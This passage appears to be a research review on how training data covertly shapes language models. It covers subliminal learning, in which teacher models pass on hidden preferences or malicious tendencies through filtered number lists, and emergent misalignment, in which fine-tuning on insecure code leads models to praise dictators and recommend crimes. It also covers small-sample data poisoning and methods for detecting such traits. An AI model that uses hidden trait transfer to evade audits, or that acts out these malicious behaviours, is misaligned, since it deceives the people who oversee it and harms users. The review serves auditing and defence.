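Cloud and colleagues reported the first of these results in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) that told it to love owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out any reference to the preference and fine-tuned a "student", a second copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but it named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline,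 according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Teachers fine-tuned to give malicious answers passed on that tendency in the same way.

The effect also appears in some other models. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained each student on 10,000 filtered examples and compared it with a student whose teacher had no special preference. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma-3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. It also varied with the preference. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, while the comparison student did so in 0.06%. But Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often.

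The team also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-preferring teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. A very simple model shows the idea. Suppose the output is w·x, where w is the list of weights and x the input, and the teacher's weights are w + d. A student that starts at w and takes a small step towards the teacher's output changes its weights by

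η (d·x) x

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and d is η(d·x)², which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, the student moves towards the teacher or stays where it is. If the student had started from other weights, the overlap with d could have been negative. The theorem covers only one sufficiently small step, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular preference will show up in the student's answers.

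*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why transfer between different models is harder. The instruction to love owls acts much like a fixed list of numbers added to the teacher's internal activity, and the student learns to add a similar list. Another model represents owls with different numbers, so the same traces don't correspond to owls in that model. Draganov and colleagues found transfer between different models with ordinary language, but Gisler and colleagues point out that some of that text was still associated with the trait.

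Gisler and colleagues ruled out most such associations in an experiment that used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. A teacher told to love dolphins reworded sentences, and the team kept only versions that preserved the meaning. Training on sentences about unrelated subjects raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, and training on sentences that insulted dolphins raised it by 18.1 points. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. Someone reading the insults would expect them to have the opposite effect. For the other three animals, which the team tested only with unrelated sentences, the changes in preference were small or indistinguishable from chance.

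The effect is fragile, though. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights and occurred only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. These results suggest that the risk is greatest for people who adapt open models with LoRA. However, the effect was also reliable in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

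A shared starting point is realistic, because developers do train models on text from closely related ones. OpenAI's goblins probably spread partly in this way, although the word was visible in that data. Some training methods don't produce any teacher's text to inspect. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), students wrote their own answers and a malicious teacher only scored each token. The malicious tendency transferred more strongly than when the students trained on the teacher's text. These students also used LoRA, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with full fine-tuning, but it does mean that an auditor should test the teacher as well as the data.

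### Flawed code and praise for dictators

Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, comes from data with a visible flaw, unlike subliminal learning, in which the data have no visible connection to the behaviour. The flaw's effects spread far beyond the subject of the training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts the original experiment. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, although an auditor who checked only the code would have rated the two datasets the same.

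Even harmless opinions can have this effect. Woodruff (2025) produced it with unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Developers would have no safety reason to filter these out.

The most popular explanation is that training brings out a character the model has already learned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature that became more active normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models give fewer. The researchers suggest that activating such a character helps the model predict the bad advice, but produces the character's other behaviour too.

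Nadaf tested a similar idea in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. During fine-tuning, blocking the internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one lowered the rate of malicious answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But the targeted blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that developers can keep that behaviour and remove only its side effects. In Nadaf's runs with code, the security-course version caused malicious answers at least as often as the ordinary version (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%), so this smaller model didn't reproduce the original difference between the two versions.

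Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more malicious answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content roughly halved the rate of malicious answers on average. If the model had changed character completely, its answers should depend less on format.

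The two explanations could both be partly right, since a character could become active mainly on questions that resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues' account is more useful to an auditor, who can use it to choose which questions to test first. It also fits Askin and colleagues' experiments, in which malicious behaviour spread more readily to the same kind of task, such as giving advice, than to other kinds of task on the same subject. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as an open question, and notes that measured rates change substantially when a different judge model scores the same answers.

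Most of these experiments used only bad fine-tuning data, which is unusual in practice. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, they saw mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. About 120 correct programming examples were enough to reverse almost all of the effect.

The source of the text also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind malicious answers. They found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models malicious, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. Ordinary web text may therefore be less risky than the synthetic data that developers often use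 for fine-tuning.

Harmful documents can alter a model even when they make up a small share of its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that roughly the same small number of deliberately harmful documents could alter models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. So the larger the corpus, the less likely a random sample of a given size is to include one of them.

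### When filtering helps

Filtering all toxic text out of training data can make a model's toxicity harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Before any correction, the models' output became more toxic as the share of forum posts rose. After the researchers steered the models' internal activity away from toxicity, models trained with about 10% forum posts were less toxic than the model trained only on clean text.

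Their explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for, so concepts overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as

E(i) = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity overlaps with another concept by 0.8, steering by one unit along the toxicity direction also moves the model by 0.8 units along the other. In a toy network, concepts overlapped less when they appeared more often in the training data. A model that has seen more toxic text may therefore represent toxicity more separately, and steering then does less damage to its other abilities.

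The evidence for this in the larger models is modest. Classifiers applied to the models' internal activity recognised toxic text only about one percentage point better, on average, in the model trained on 25% forum posts than in the one trained on none. The benefit also depends on the correction, and anyone using the uncorrected model would get more toxic output.

Filtering works better at keeping a model from learning specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model on tests of the subject and did as well on other tests. Their scores on the subject stayed low through fine-tuning on up to 300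 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as other safeguards withstood. The models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

A model has difficulty working out rare technical facts from other text, but it can produce abuse by combining ordinary words. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image models still produced unsafe images when their training data included none that a filter had rated unsafe, apparently by combining parts of safe images. Later fine-tuning on only safe images made the models produce unsafe ones more often, so data that looked harmless worked against the filtering.

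### Predicting what data will do

Some methods judge an example by how it would change a particular model. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are the best-known approach. Researchers run a model with instructions to be evil and again with instructions to be kind, and take the average difference in its internal activity as a direction v. They then score a training example by

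v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a is the model's internal activity, x the prompt, y the training answer and y′ the answer the model would have given anyway. Suppose a villain's speech in a story scores 6.0 along v, and the model's own version scores 5.8. A calm piece of wrong medical advice scores 1.5, and the model's own answer scores 0.3. A filter that used only the training answers' scores would remove the speech first. The persona-vector method subtracts the score of the model's own answer, which leaves 0.2 for the speech and 1.2 for the medical advice, so it would remove the advice first.

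Kowal and colleagues included this score in their retraining tests. In many settings it worked about as well as influence functions and was about eight times as fast. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the models' "evil" or flattery ratings. But someone still has to choose the trait first. Half the examples in these tests were bad, and a real dataset would probably contain a much smaller share.

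Internal features can also give a warning soon after training. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although they still found no malicious answers in their behavioural test.

Scoring examples one at a time can miss an effect that builds up over many of them. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probable each number list was under the teacher's hidden instruction than under neutral instructions. This score barely predicted the effect of training on a single list, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. But when they trained models on groups of lists, each group's average score predicted how far the model had moved after 200 training steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85.

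Two newer methods don't require anyone to name the trait. Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher, then look for the change that all the models share. They divide the average change in each direction by its variance across datasets. For example, if the changes related to a hidden preference are 1.05, 1.05 and 0.90, and those related to a useful skill are 2, 8 and 5, the skill has the larger average, but dividing by the variance gives 200 for the preference and 0.83 for the skill. Exaggerating the resulting direction makes the model mention the preference in unrelated answers, where a person can notice it. The method recovered hidden animal preferences, but it requires several varied datasets from the same teacher.

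Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, work from a single dataset. Their method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt s that makes the training answers most probable, by minimising the average of

−log p(y | x, s)

The method first finds a list of numbers that works as a prompt, then has the model put that prompt into words and keeps the wording that best fits the data. The researchers tested it on number lists from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. A lower loss in the table means a better fit.

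| System prompt | Loss | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's real prompt | 0.410 | – |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| None | 0.523 | – |
| Proposed by GPT-5.4-mini after seeing examples | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.4-mini had access to examples and the scores of its earlier guesses, but it never named the right animal. It proposed prompts about number puzzles, which the data resemble. SALVE also found the preference in some datasets that hadn't changed the student's behaviour, so a positive result doesn't prove that training on the data will do harm.

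The researchers also tried SALVE on examples they had selected from real human preference data that made models flattering or malicious. It recovered prompts describing those traits, even when one model had guided the selection and a different one was trained. In all these tests, a single hidden instruction had shaped the whole dataset. An ordinary corpus comes from many sources with different tendencies, so a single prompt would probably describe it much less well.
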